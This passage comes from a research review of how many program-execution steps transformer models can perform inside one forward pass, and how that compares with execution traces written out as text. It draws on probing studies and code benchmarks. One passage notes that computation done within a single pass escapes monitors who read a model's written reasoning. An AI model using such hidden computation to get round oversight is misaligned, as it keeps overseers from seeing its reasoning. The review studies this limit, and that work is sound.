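| Written steps grow polynomially | Solves exactly the problems in P, those with a polynomial-time algorithm | None |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which writing out a logarithmic number of steps would help. Their claim that a number of steps proportional to the input length makes transformers strictly more powerful depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

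The impossibility results apply to exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so they don't rule out a model that handles every program anyone would give it. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) estimate that 32 layers are enough to simulate a finite automaton on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers on strings of up to about 440,000.

These numbers depend heavily on the construction. They correspond to about four layers per round of merging, plus five more. The paper's main construction, which reuses the same layers in every round, needs eight layers per round plus nine more, so the same calculation gives only about seven symbols for 32 layers.

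### Which loops compress

A loop compresses well if two iterations merge into a rule that is no more complicated than one iteration. The loop in the five-line program adds `i` to `b`, and two additions merge into one. The whole loop adds 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and with `range(n)` it would add n(n − 1)/2, so a model can get the answer without following any iterations. Repeated assignments also compress because only the last one counts. The update `x = (5 * x + 3) % 10` compresses too, since any number of repetitions is still one multiplication and one addition modulo 10. Two repetitions give 5(5x + 3) + 3 = 25x + 18, which is 5x + 8 modulo 10.

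The Collatz loop is different:

```
for _ in range(k):
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

Which branch runs depends on the current value of `n`. Merging two iterations gives three cases instead of two:

- If n is divisible by 4, the result is n/4.
- If n is even but not divisible by 4, the result is (3n + 2)/2.
- If n is odd, the result is (3n + 1)/2.

Merging three iterations into one rule takes five cases, merging ten takes 144 and merging twenty takes 17,711. The number of cases grows by a factor of about 1.6 per iteration. Nobody has found a compact formula for the value after k iterations or proved that none exists.

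A shortcut can exist even when a branch depends on the current value. For example, if a program repeatedly runs either `x = min(x + 1, 9)` or `x = max(x - 1, 0)`, the effect of each line depends on whether `x` has already reached 0 or 9. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for this kind of problem, however many lines run and however many values `x` can take, if the architecture adds a max-pooling operation. Their solution finds the most recent time `x` hit a boundary and adds up the increments and decrements since then. Some attention heads in a model they trained on the task also detected these boundaries.

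The logarithmic method still works on Collatz if `n` stays within a fixed range, because the loop is then a finite automaton with one state per number. But Liu and colleagues' construction needs a feed-forward network whose width grows with the square of the number of states. Starting values below 100 can lead to numbers as high as 9,232, so the automaton would need about 10,000 states and the network a width of about 100 million. Tracking four variables that each hold a digit from 0 to 9 would also take 10,000 states. In practice, a shortcut has to exploit some structure in the program, as is possible with addition and swapping.

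### What training finds

A transformer that can express a solution won't necessarily learn it. Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. But training was unstable, and the solutions generalized poorly to other distributions. Models trained to compute the parity of sequences in which half the symbols were 1 became less accurate when that share changed, probably because they counted the 1s and then decided whether the count was odd, which fails for counts that were rare in training. Their accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. A model that learned a shortcut for a loop could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar number of iterations.

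In some cases, training provably fails to find a solution that exists. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the answer is the parity of some of the input bits, and the model has to discover which ones. Earlier proofs show that if gradient-based training sees only the final answers, it can't do better than guessing within a polynomial number of samples and training steps. Huang and colleagues first trained on written partial results, which merge the relevant bits in pairs, and then removed those steps one level at a time. They proved that this teaches a transformer with log₂ k layers to give the answer for k relevant bits in one pass, so eight bits take three layers. The proof covers a simplified transformer with an attention mask tailored to the task.

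Merrill and Sabharwal tested depth directly and reported that a logarithmic number of layers was necessary and sufficient for learning hard automata. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the same experiments more cautiously, as a sign that logarithmic depth might be necessary in training. Writing out intermediate results can also help. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues trained models to apply up to five functions in a row, and the models that wrote out each intermediate result did better on unseen combinations of functions.

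Architecture also affects which algorithm a model learns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found that looped transformers, which pass the input through the same block of layers several times, learned to process sequences of permutations from left to right, while ordinary transformers learned to merge the permutations in parallel. The looped models learned to go only as fast as their training required. For permutations of four objects, models with as many loops as permutations advanced by one permutation per loop, and models with a quarter as many loops advanced by four.

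Complexity class was a poor guide to what these models could learn. Some of the looped models fully learned the even permutations of five objects but got stuck on the full set of permutations, although both problems are as hard as any in NC¹. The table of possible merges is 120 by 120 for the full set and 60 by 60 for the even permutations. The models got past this difficulty when they were taught the merging operation first. For code, this suggests that the number of possible states may matter more to a trained model than whether a program falls in TC⁰.

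### Hops against depth

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps fit into a given depth. Their prompts list the links of a closed loop of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, then give a starting node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. In code, this would be `x = nxt[x]` repeated up to 15 times. Each hop has a known correct node, and the researchers probed for these nodes at the position just before the answer. They compared looped models with an ordinary 32-layer model, all trained from scratch and with at most about 26 million parameters. The probing results below for the looped models are from eight-hop walks.

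| Model | Runs that solved all 15 hop lengths | Where the nodes became readable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, looped 16 times | At least 4 of 5 | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, with the answer by loop 12 |
| 4 layers, looped 8 times | 5 of 5 | About one hop per loop, with the answer by loop 8 |
| 8 layers, looped 4 times | 5 of 5 | Several hops per loop, with the answer in loop 4 |
| 32 separate layers | 0 of 5, or 4 of 5 at a lower learning rate | Almost entirely in the last eight layers, on four-hop walks |

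All four models have a depth of 32 layers, and no model with eight or fewer solved the task. The first looped model also followed twelve hops in order, and the twelfth node was most readable after the last loop. That is nearly three layers per hop, compared with roughly one layer for some hops in the assignment chains that Wu and colleagues traced.

Like swaps, hops can be merged. If a model first computed where two hops lead from every node, then four, then eight, it could cover 15 hops in four rounds. But the probes on the looped models show the nodes appearing one after another. In the ordinary model, all the nodes appear late, but the hops may have happened earlier, because the probes read only the position before the answer and earlier layers could have followed the links at other positions.

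Sesodia and colleagues also tested whether the looped models used these states. They replaced the hidden states with those from an input with the same links but a different starting node, then ran the remaining loops. In two of three runs of the four-layer model, replacing the states after the second loop or later always changed the answer to the one for the other starting node. This shows that the copied states determine the answer, but they could contain the starting node or a partly finished result as well as the current node.

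A stricter test copied states from a prompt with different links. If the model continued from the current node, it would follow one prompt's links up to the copy and the other's afterwards. This happened more often than chance in only one of five runs of the four-layer model, and in at most 19% of cases in that run. The readable sequence of nodes is therefore good evidence that the models compute the hops in order, but weaker evidence that each loop reads the current node and looks up the next link.

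Longer walks were much harder to learn. With 32 nodes, the looped four-layer model learned six hops in one run, one hop in another and none in a third, while the ordinary model never learned more than one. Huginn-3.5B, a much larger looped model pretrained on general text, has shown little sign of such a chain in lens experiments. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this is partly because those experiments did not train probes. In their own models, the lens often missed nodes that probes could read. They also point out that Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops and on text without a correct intermediate answer at every step.

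## How many steps do trained models manage before accuracy falls?

Small networks trained only on hops can follow 13 to 15 of them in one pass. Pretrained models, which learned code along with everything else, do much worse when they must answer immediately. In most of the measurements below, their accuracy drops sharply between two and seven steps, though not all the studies define a step or a drop the same way.

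### More arithmetic, more function calls

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from short Python programs. Each family of programs has three difficulty levels, with about 1,350 programs per level. Computing programs have two, three or four arithmetic steps, and Function Call programs have one, two or three nested calls. Their main measure is the share of Resolved runs, in which the right digit reaches Readiness and the model then outputs it.

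On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this share fell from 42.6% to 12.6% when arithmetic steps increased from two to four, and from 61.1% to 2.5% when calls increased from one to three. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model fails at different stages in the two task families. With more arithmetic, it reaches a usable answer almost as often but loses it more often afterwards. With more calls, it reaches a usable answer half as often, and the share of runs in which no digit stands out near the last layers rises from 19.1% to 57.4%.

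To check this, the table uses their own figures to split each Resolved share into the share of runs that reached Readiness and the share of those runs that kept the right answer to the end.

| Programs | Reached Readiness | Resolved | Ready answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arithmetic steps | 68.0% | 42.6% | 63% |
| 4 arithmetic steps | 60.1% | 12.6% | 21% |
| 1 call | about 79% | 61.1% | 77% |
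| 3 nested calls | about 40% | 2.5% | 6% |

For arithmetic, the split supports the paper's conclusion. For nested calls, the share of runs that reached Readiness halved, while the share of ready answers that survived fell to about a twelfth, so most of the decline seems to come after Readiness, as it does for arithmetic. The paper's reading of nested calls could still be right if many answers at three calls appeared ready only by chance, because runs that never had an answer would then be counted as having lost one.

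Resolved is a stricter measure than accuracy, because a run can end in the right digit without ever passing the Readiness test. Among Function Call runs that never passed it, 32.0% still gave the right answer with one call and 4.0% with three nested calls. Adding these to the Resolved runs gives an accuracy of roughly two thirds with one call and 5% with three. Picking a digit at random would be right about 10% of the time, so with three calls the model did worse than chance and must have favoured particular wrong digits or sometimes written something else. In a sample of 112 runs that lost a ready answer, 28 ended in something other than a digit.

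Depth mattered much less in Value Tracking, where going from one function or container to three changed outcomes only moderately. Loops were harder, even with only two to four iterations, and extra iterations changed the balance between Resolved runs and runs that never reached Readiness. We can't tell from such short loops how accurate the models would be after ten or twenty iterations.

### Direct answers on ordinary code

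Benchmarks of ordinary code rarely count steps, but they show how well models predict a program's output directly. Chen and colleagues gave 20 open-weight models the same 200 examples from CRUXEval-O and asked for each function's output directly. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 40.0% with 1.5 billion parameters, 50.5% with 7 billion and 54.0% with 14 billion. Qwen3 went from 27.5% with 0.6 billion parameters to 55.0% with 14 billion. The standard error on 200 examples is about 3.5 points, so Qwen2.5-Coder's gain from 7 to 14 billion parameters could be noise.

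The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest score, 1.0%, mainly because it copied the placeholder `??` from the prompt instead of giving an answer. It did this on 98.8% of the examples in the full benchmark. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 27.0%.

Most CRUXEval answers are also several tokens long, so even a short direct answer is not strictly produced in one pass, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes about its own 32-token limit. The first tokens can help the model produce the later ones. In a small pilot with two-digit results, Chen and colleagues found that when the model got the tens digit wrong, replacing it with the right one made the ones digit easier to recover.

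Other benchmarks include questions about values in the middle of a run. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 programming problems, 255 different solutions to them, and 243 questions about intermediate states, such as what a running total holds right after a `break`. The answers come from execution traces. The table gives scores for five of the eight models. The strict output score counts a problem only if the model predicts every test output for every solution.

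| Model | Outputs, asked directly (strict) | Intermediate values, asked directly | Intermediate values, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1% | 61.9% | 63.0% |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in the GPT-5 row "superficial execution", meaning that a model gets the output right without working out the states that lead to it. The other rows make this hard to accept as a general finding, since Claude 3.7 shows the opposite pattern and three of the five models answered intermediate questions about equally well with and without written steps. The very low scores of GPT-5 and o3 could come from how these models responded to the direct prompt, which asks them to complete a line of code with the function's output. Gao and colleagues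 also don't say whether they turned off the hidden reasoning that GPT-5 and o3 normally do before answering. If they didn't, the output scores in those rows are not direct predictions. The strict scores are also all multiples of 1/91, which doesn't fit 60 problems.

Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in older models with their REval benchmark. Its four tasks build on one another, so a model that follows the program should not get a later one right after missing an earlier one. They measured this with a consistency score, which averaged 10.3, and every open-source model they tested scored below 20. A correct output from these models was therefore weak evidence that they had the intermediate states right.

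In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) studied code closer to real software. They collected 1,200 problems from existing benchmarks and popular Python projects, each consisting of a method and the methods it calls. They then measured nine kinds of complexity, including nesting, calls to outside libraries and the number of variables. On each measure, they labeled the lowest quarter of problems "low" and the highest quarter "high", and they used the majority label to place each problem in a simpler or a more complex group. All the programs from earlier code-reasoning studies fell into the simpler group.

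Ten models did much worse on the complex group, with average scores falling by 36.2% for predicting outputs, 20.9% for predicting loop variables and 48.6% for predicting which branches run. The models struggled most with nested constructs, and the problems whose outputs they got wrong had longer call chains. This agrees with the Function Call results, but long call chains in real projects tend to come with more variables and deeper nesting, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the calls. Five of the ten models reason at length before they answer, and Liu and colleagues found that high reasoning effort consistently beat low effort, so the averages probably understate how much accuracy falls when models answer directly.

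### Larger models with reasoning switched off

Many commercial models reason before answering by default, which makes it awkward to test them on direct prediction. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) turned reasoning off for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by setting its reasoning effort to "none". They wanted to know how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning, since people who monitor models by reading that reasoning would miss anything that happens inside one pass.

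Xu and colleagues used a task in which the model has to find a path in a graph. Several branches of equal length lead out from a start node. The prompt names the last node of one branch, and the model has to name the first node after the start on that branch. If the branches are S–a–b–c and S–d–e–f and the target is f, the answer is d. All branches look alike from the start, so the model has to trace the whole branch. The researchers trained each model on one branch length at a time, with no credit for partial progress.

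A small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned branches of three nodes but failed at four. Adding layers or attention heads didn't help. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, pretrained models fine-tuned on the task, reached five nodes and failed at six. Nobody outside OpenAI can fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues only prompted it. It reached five without examples and seven with worked examples.

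Models failed on a 13-node graph with two branches of six nodes but easily solved larger graphs with shorter branches, so graph size does not explain the failures.

These limits are generous because a model passes at a given length if it does detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches (two, three, four, five or ten). GPT-5.4's limit of seven is therefore the longest branch at which it showed any skill, and it may have answered most questions of that length wrong.

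Without examples, GPT-5.4 managed one node more than GPT-4o. With examples, the gap was at least two, because GPT-4o could not get past five nodes even after fine-tuning. The two versions are dated August 2024 and March 2026, so the limit rose by one or two steps in 19 months, while the models improved greatly at almost everything else.

Progress looks faster on questions that chain facts together. For example, naming the capital of the country where a given person was born takes two recalled facts, or hops. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 17% of two-hop questions and 5% of three-hop questions without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, answered 46% and 18% correctly.

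Adding filler text that counts from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores to 60% and 34%, and Opus 4's to 31% and 7%. The filler contains no information about the question and adds no layers, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute in parallel. If these models were limited only by the number of steps that fit in their layers, filler should not help much. More likely, they also lacked room to look up several facts at once.

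Google's interface does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the author wrote the start of the model's answer for it and counted any response that still contained reasoning as wrong. The author calls this method "somewhat hacky" and sees a small chance that the Gemini scores are much too high. The two models also come from different companies, so the gap between them is not due only to model generation.

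A smaller open model did badly even on problems of the lengths it had trained on. *SanSi* (2026), which proposes a looped model, compares it with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on two tasks. One asks where objects end up after a series of swaps, like the four-variable program in the previous section. The other gives a chain of people who each say that another person lies or tells the truth, and asks whether the last one is truthful. Every problem contains as many irrelevant steps as relevant ones. Both models trained on problems with up to eight steps. On both tasks, Qwen3.5-4B stayed at or above 75% accuracy only up to three steps, and even with four times as much training it did no better than guessing on lengths it had not seen.

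Swaps can be combined in pairs, and so can steps in the liar puzzle, because all that matters is whether the number of "lies" in the chain is odd or even. A pretrained transformer with enough layers could therefore in principle handle far more than three steps. The looped model, with about a third of the parameters, reached 11 steps on the liar puzzle after four loops and nine on swaps after eight. This suggests that Qwen3.5-4B did not learn to combine steps this way, or could not separate the relevant steps from the others quickly enough to do so.

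### Collapse or steady decline

Papers often say that accuracy collapses after a certain number of steps. A simple model of steady decline is useful for checking such claims. If a model keeps a fixed fraction p of its accuracy with every step, its accuracy after n steps is

pⁿ

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) fitted this kind of curve to 6,000 trials with five models that wrote out their reasoning. In the hardest of its three domains, the best model had p = 0.863, so its accuracy fell to one half after about 4.7 steps. The curve has no sudden drop, although the paper describes this as a collapse by step five. Small differences in p matter a lot over long runs. After 50 steps, a model with p = 0.92 would be right 1.5% of the time, and one with p = 0.98 would be right 36% of the time.

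The results for direct prediction on arithmetic also fit a steady decline. The averages over all levels imply that about 23% of the Computing runs with three steps were Resolved, compared with 42.6% for two steps and 12.6% for four, so each extra step multiplied the share by about 0.54. The decline was not steady for nested calls. The implied share for two calls is about 18%, so the second call cut the share to less than a third of its previous value, and the third cut it to about a seventh of what remained. Three points are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but "collapse" fairly describes the drop for calls and is too strong for arithmetic.

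Xu and colleagues found both abrupt and gradual drops in accuracy in the same models. When they trained a model on one branch length at a time, accuracy fell from near-perfect at one length to chance at the next. When they tested a model that had learned a shorter length on longer branches, accuracy declined gradually, and the best models stayed above chance up to eight nodes. The models could carry out the method on branches that were too long for them to learn it from scratch.

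Their errors also suggest that they stop partway through the computation. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, tested on branches longer than those it had trained on, usually gave a later node on the correct branch instead of the first. These answers made up 95% of its errors. Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it works backwards from the target towards the start, so a model that ran out of layers would stop at an intermediate node.

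Models that reason before answering fail at greater depths, and some fail abruptly. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), current models could write up to 64,000 tokens before answering yes-or-no questions that needed a chain of deductions. Most declined sharply after a depth of 10, and several approached 50%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 and then declined at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was similarly accurate up to 12 but fell to near 50% at 22. A fixed loss per step would cause a more gradual decline, in which a model that was right 90% of the time at depth 12 would be right about 83% of the time at depth 22.

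### Why no single number of steps holds

The table brings together the results for direct prediction. The approximate figures are those implied by the averages.

| Task | Model | One step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic programs (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | One arithmetic step | Resolved: 42.6% at 2, about 23% at 3, 12.6% at 4 |
| Nested calls (same benchmark) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | One function call | Resolved: 61.1% at 1, about 18% at 2, 2.5% at 3 |
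| Passing a value unchanged (same benchmark) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | One function or container | Resolved: 70.8% over 1 to 3, with a moderate change |
| Loops (same benchmark) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | One iteration | Resolved: 35.5% over 2 to 4 |
| Swaps and liar puzzles (*SanSi*) | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | One swap or statement | At least 75% accuracy up to 3 |
| Graph paths (Xu and colleagues) | 8-layer transformer | One node on the branch | Above chance at 3, not at 4 |
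| Graph paths | Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | One node on the branch | Above chance at 5, not at 6 |
| Graph paths | GPT-5.4, with examples | One node on the branch | Above chance up to 7 |
| Chained facts (Redwood Research) | Claude Opus 4 | One recalled fact | 17% at 2, 5% at 3 |
| Chained facts | Gemini 3 Pro | One recalled fact | 46% at 2, 18% at 3 |

The steps in this table involve different amounts of work. A function call in Chen and colleagues' programs can involve passing an argument, testing a condition and doing a sum. Steps in the graph task can also be counted in two ways. A branch of seven nodes has only six links between the target and the answer, so GPT-5.4's seven nodes would be six hops if counted like referential depth.

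The choice of threshold matters just as much. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro scores 60% on two hops and 34% on three. It therefore manages at least three hops under Xu and colleagues' rule, which counts any accuracy above guessing, two if accuracy must be at least 50%, and fewer than two at the 75% that *SanSi* requires.

Accuracy can also depend partly on how the code presents the steps. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on loops than on unrolled versions with the same execution steps, and its advantage was largest when every iteration updated two variables. Chen and colleagues compared 107 matched pairs of this kind and found that the hidden states stayed similar up to layer 21, after which the loop version favoured the right digit more and more strongly. Copying the feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the unrolled run corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying the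 attention output of layer 26 corrected none.

Training has a larger effect than any of these. In earlier work, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long search problems. The models were nearly perfect at 15 or more steps in a single pass, because they could learn the short cases first and extend the same method. Xu and colleagues contrast this with their own small transformer, which saw only one length at a time and managed only three steps.

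## How does execution written out as text differ from execution inside one pass?

A model that writes down the program state after every line doesn't have to compute the whole run in one forward pass. For the five-line program, it writes `a = 3`, then `a = 3, b = 7`, and so on, and each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. When it reaches the second run of `b = b + i`, its input already contains `b = 7` and `i = 1`, so it only has to find these two numbers and add them. A loop with 300 iterations makes the text longer, but each pass still carries out at most one step. This is why, in theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any finite automaton if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the input's length.

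Writing out the execution also changes how the model stores a value. The program's text has no position for the value of `b` after the second iteration, but the trace has one, at the token `8`. That token records the value exactly, and every later pass can attend to it, whereas a hidden state may contain only a noisy estimate.

The disadvantages are cost and accumulating error. Writing out all the variables after each of the example's nine steps takes 24 values, while direct prediction takes one. A wrong token is also as definite as a right one, and the steps after it will usually build on the mistake. If steps fail independently, accuracy again follows pⁿ, where p is now the accuracy per step. At 99.9% per step, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time:

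0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model would need to make no more than about one error in 20,000 steps to have an even chance of completing the longest run described below, which has 14,055 steps.

### Ways of writing a trace

The practice of writing execution out as text goes back to Nye and colleagues, who in 2021 trained language models to write the state after every line of a Python function before giving its return value. The models predicted outputs better this way than when they answered directly. Nye and colleagues called the intermediate text a scratchpad.

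Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, compared several kinds of scratchpad. They collected about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs for them with a language model and with fuzzing (automatic generation of test inputs), and recorded more than 1.5 million executions. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, on different versions of the same traces:

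- Direct prediction gives only the return value.
- The plain scratchpad gives each executed line and all local variables after it.
- The compact scratchpad gives only the variables that changed, which cuts the 24 values in the example to 7.
- The dynamic scratchpad keeps a single state. The model sees the program and the current state and writes the next one, which replaces the old one in the following prompt.

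A state has to contain more than the variables. In the loop `for c in ('a', 'b', 'a')`, `c` is `'a'` in both the first and third iterations, so the researchers added an iteration count to the state. They trained one dynamic model, Line-1, to predict the state after the next line, and another, Line-n, to predict it up to ten lines ahead. Instruction-1 advances by a single bytecode instruction, one of the smaller operations into which Python translates each line.

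The table shows how often each model predicted the right output on CRUXEval and on just under 100 MBPP functions with nested loops. The numbers in brackets are the average number of steps in successful runs.

| Method | CRUXEval | MBPP, nested loops |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| Plain scratchpad | 78.7% (10.8 lines) | 64.5% (58.2 lines) |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% (11.8 lines) | 77.4% (73.9 lines) |
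| Line-1 | 73.3% (8.3 lines) | 73.1% (73.8 lines) |
| Line-n | 60.8% (2.9 lines) | 43.0% (15.4 lines) |
| Instruction-1 | 73.5% (38.8 instructions) | 78.5% (351.3 instructions) |

Almost every kind of written trace beat direct prediction by a wide margin. The exception was Line-n on the nested loops, which did slightly worse.

Most errors on CRUXEval came from finding a character at a given position in a string or predicting what Python's built-in string methods return. Smaller steps don't help with a built-in method, because Python runs it as a single instruction. Keeping the history does help with indexing, because the previous iteration's character gives the model a hint about the next one. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues give this as the main reason the plain scratchpad beat Line-1 on CRUXEval.

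The formula pⁿ fits Line-1's results on CRUXEval but not on nested loops. Line-1 predicted 96.3% of individual CRUXEval states completely correctly, and 0.963 to the power 8.3 is 73%, almost exactly its score on whole functions. The match is partly luck, because 8.3 is the average length of successful runs. At the same accuracy per step, runs of 73.8 lines would succeed only about 6% of the time, yet Line-1 got 73.1% of the nested-loop functions right. The error rate therefore depends heavily on what the lines do, so accuracy per step measured on one kind of program doesn't carry over to another.

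### Runs of up to 14,055 steps

For longer runs, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used three short functions. The first counts the iterations a number needs to reach 1 under the Collatz rule, the second counts up to n in four binary digits, and the third computes the n-th Fibonacci number. They tested the first two on nine inputs (4, 5, 8, 18, 103, 457, 1127, 2620 and 3038) and the Fibonacci function on the first five of these.

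| Method | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Plain scratchpad | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Compact scratchpad | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Line-1 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Line-n | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

Direct prediction was right on Collatz up to n = 18 and wrong on everything larger. Starting from 18, the loop runs 20 times, far more than the few steps that pretrained models usually manage in one pass, so the model may have memorised the answer. The researchers renamed each function to `f` to make recall harder, but the line `n = 3 * n + 1` is easy to recognise, and lists of Collatz counts and Fibonacci numbers are common online.

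The binary counter fits this explanation, since its outputs are less likely to appear in such lists. Direct prediction was right only for n = 8. It failed even for n = 4, where the loop runs four times and the answer is just 4 in binary. With 16 possible outputs, one success in nine is about what guessing would give.

The plain scratchpad did no better than direct prediction on Collatz and Fibonacci, although it wrote dozens of lines. It failed from n = 103 on, where the Collatz run has about 350 lines. Limited space could be the cause, since the models worked with at most 8,192 tokens. That leaves about 23 tokens for each of those lines, and each line has to include the code and every variable. The paper doesn't report whether the longer traces fit. The compact scratchpad, which needs fewer tokens, succeeded at n = 103 on all three functions and failed on the next input, 457.

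Line-1 never runs out of space this way because its prompt contains only one state. For n = 3038, it made 619 correct predictions in a row on Collatz and 14,055 on the binary counter.

The longer run is easier than its length suggests. A four-digit binary counter has only 16 states and goes through them almost 190 times on the way to 3,038. Once a model has learned the 16 transitions between them, little is new except the iteration count, so its 14,055 predictions are far from independent tests.

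Line-1's one failure on the counter also doesn't look like steadily accumulating error. It failed on n = 2620 but correctly completed the longer run with n = 3038. Both runs go through the same counter values for the first 2,620 iterations, so the mistake must have come from the different value of n or from the end of the loop. With nine inputs and one model, the experiment shows that such long runs are possible but gives little evidence of how often they succeed.

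### Jumping several lines at a time

Line-n combines the two kinds of execution, because it writes some states and skips others. At each point, it predicts the state one to ten lines ahead and keeps the prediction it is most confident in. Averaged over these distances, it correctly predicted the next line to run 95.1% of the time, but the variables' values only 66.8% of the time. Line-1 was correct 99.5% and 97.7% of the time, respectively. Skipping lines therefore reduces accuracy much more for values than for the path through the program. Accuracy fell gradually with distance.

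Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also searched for the shortest chain of correct Line-n predictions from start to finish, checking each prediction against the true state. For Collatz with n = 3038, 67 predictions covered all 619 lines. Each jump averaged about nine lines, or a little over two iterations of the loop. Writing the predicted state takes several tokens, so a jump is not strictly one forward pass, but its size is consistent with the small number of steps that pretrained models can execute without writing them out. Training also capped the jumps at ten lines, and these models might have learned longer ones without that cap.

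Without the true states to guide it, Line-n often chose the wrong jump. On the binary counter, a chain of 1,520 correct predictions existed for n = 3038, but choosing jumps by confidence solved only n = 4.

### Models trained on traces at scale

In September 2025, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team released Code World Model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, described in *CWM*. After general pretraining and before fine-tuning, the team trained it on data that included recorded Python runs. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, these traces came from more than 120 million functions, 262,000 solutions to programming contests and 21,000 executable copies of software repositories. That is about 400 times as many functions as Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used. The debugger paper also describes the model as able to predict line-by-line execution reliably without an interpreter.

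CWM writes a trace as pairs of actions and states. An action is the line that runs, and the state lists every variable afterwards, with two dots in place of any value that hasn't changed, as *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains. For the five-line program, the second run of the loop body would look roughly like this:

```
Action: b = b + i
State: {"a": .., "b": 8, "i": ..}
```

This saves tokens but brings back part of the problem that direct prediction has with reassigned variables, because the model has to find the last state that gives a number for `i` and ignore the earlier ones. Length also remains a limit, since CWM was trained with inputs of up to about 131,000 tokens, which would leave only about nine tokens per line for a run of 14,055 lines.

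Learning to write traces doesn't seem to make a model much better at other tasks. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed 10% compact traces into ordinary fine-tuning data, the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt rose from 56.7% to 58.5%, a gain of about three of its 164 problems. They found no conclusive improvement on code generation.

### When the value appears inside the model

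A written trace shows when a model writes a value, but the model may have computed it earlier. It could compute the answer while reading the question and then write steps that lead to it.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this with short arithmetic problems such as `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?`. Three solved examples showed the model how to write its steps. For the problem above, it repeats each equation, gives its result, substitutes the result into the next equation and ends with `A = 6`. The nine open-weight models solved nearly all the problems, except that the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, did worse on the harder ones.

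They trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. The table gives the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the written steps began.

| Problem | Variable | Operations needed | Before the steps | During the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `A = 1 + B, B = 2` | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
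| `A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A` | A | 1 | 49.2% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3` | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 100% |

Kudo and colleagues counted a value as present once a probe reached 90% accuracy. By that standard, the only values present before the models wrote out their steps were those the question stated outright, such as `B = 2`. They conclude that the models computed the answers while writing, not on first reading the question.

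For answers that need two or more operations, the evidence is strong. Five of the nine models had the same early accuracy, 17.8%, on the final answer to the third problem. A probe that always gave the most common digit would probably score about the same, so the hidden states seem to contain almost nothing about that answer.

The results are less clear for values that need one operation. Early accuracy for B was 50.5%, far above that floor, and 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B. The models seem to have worked out part of the sum while reading, or to have worked it out in only some problems.

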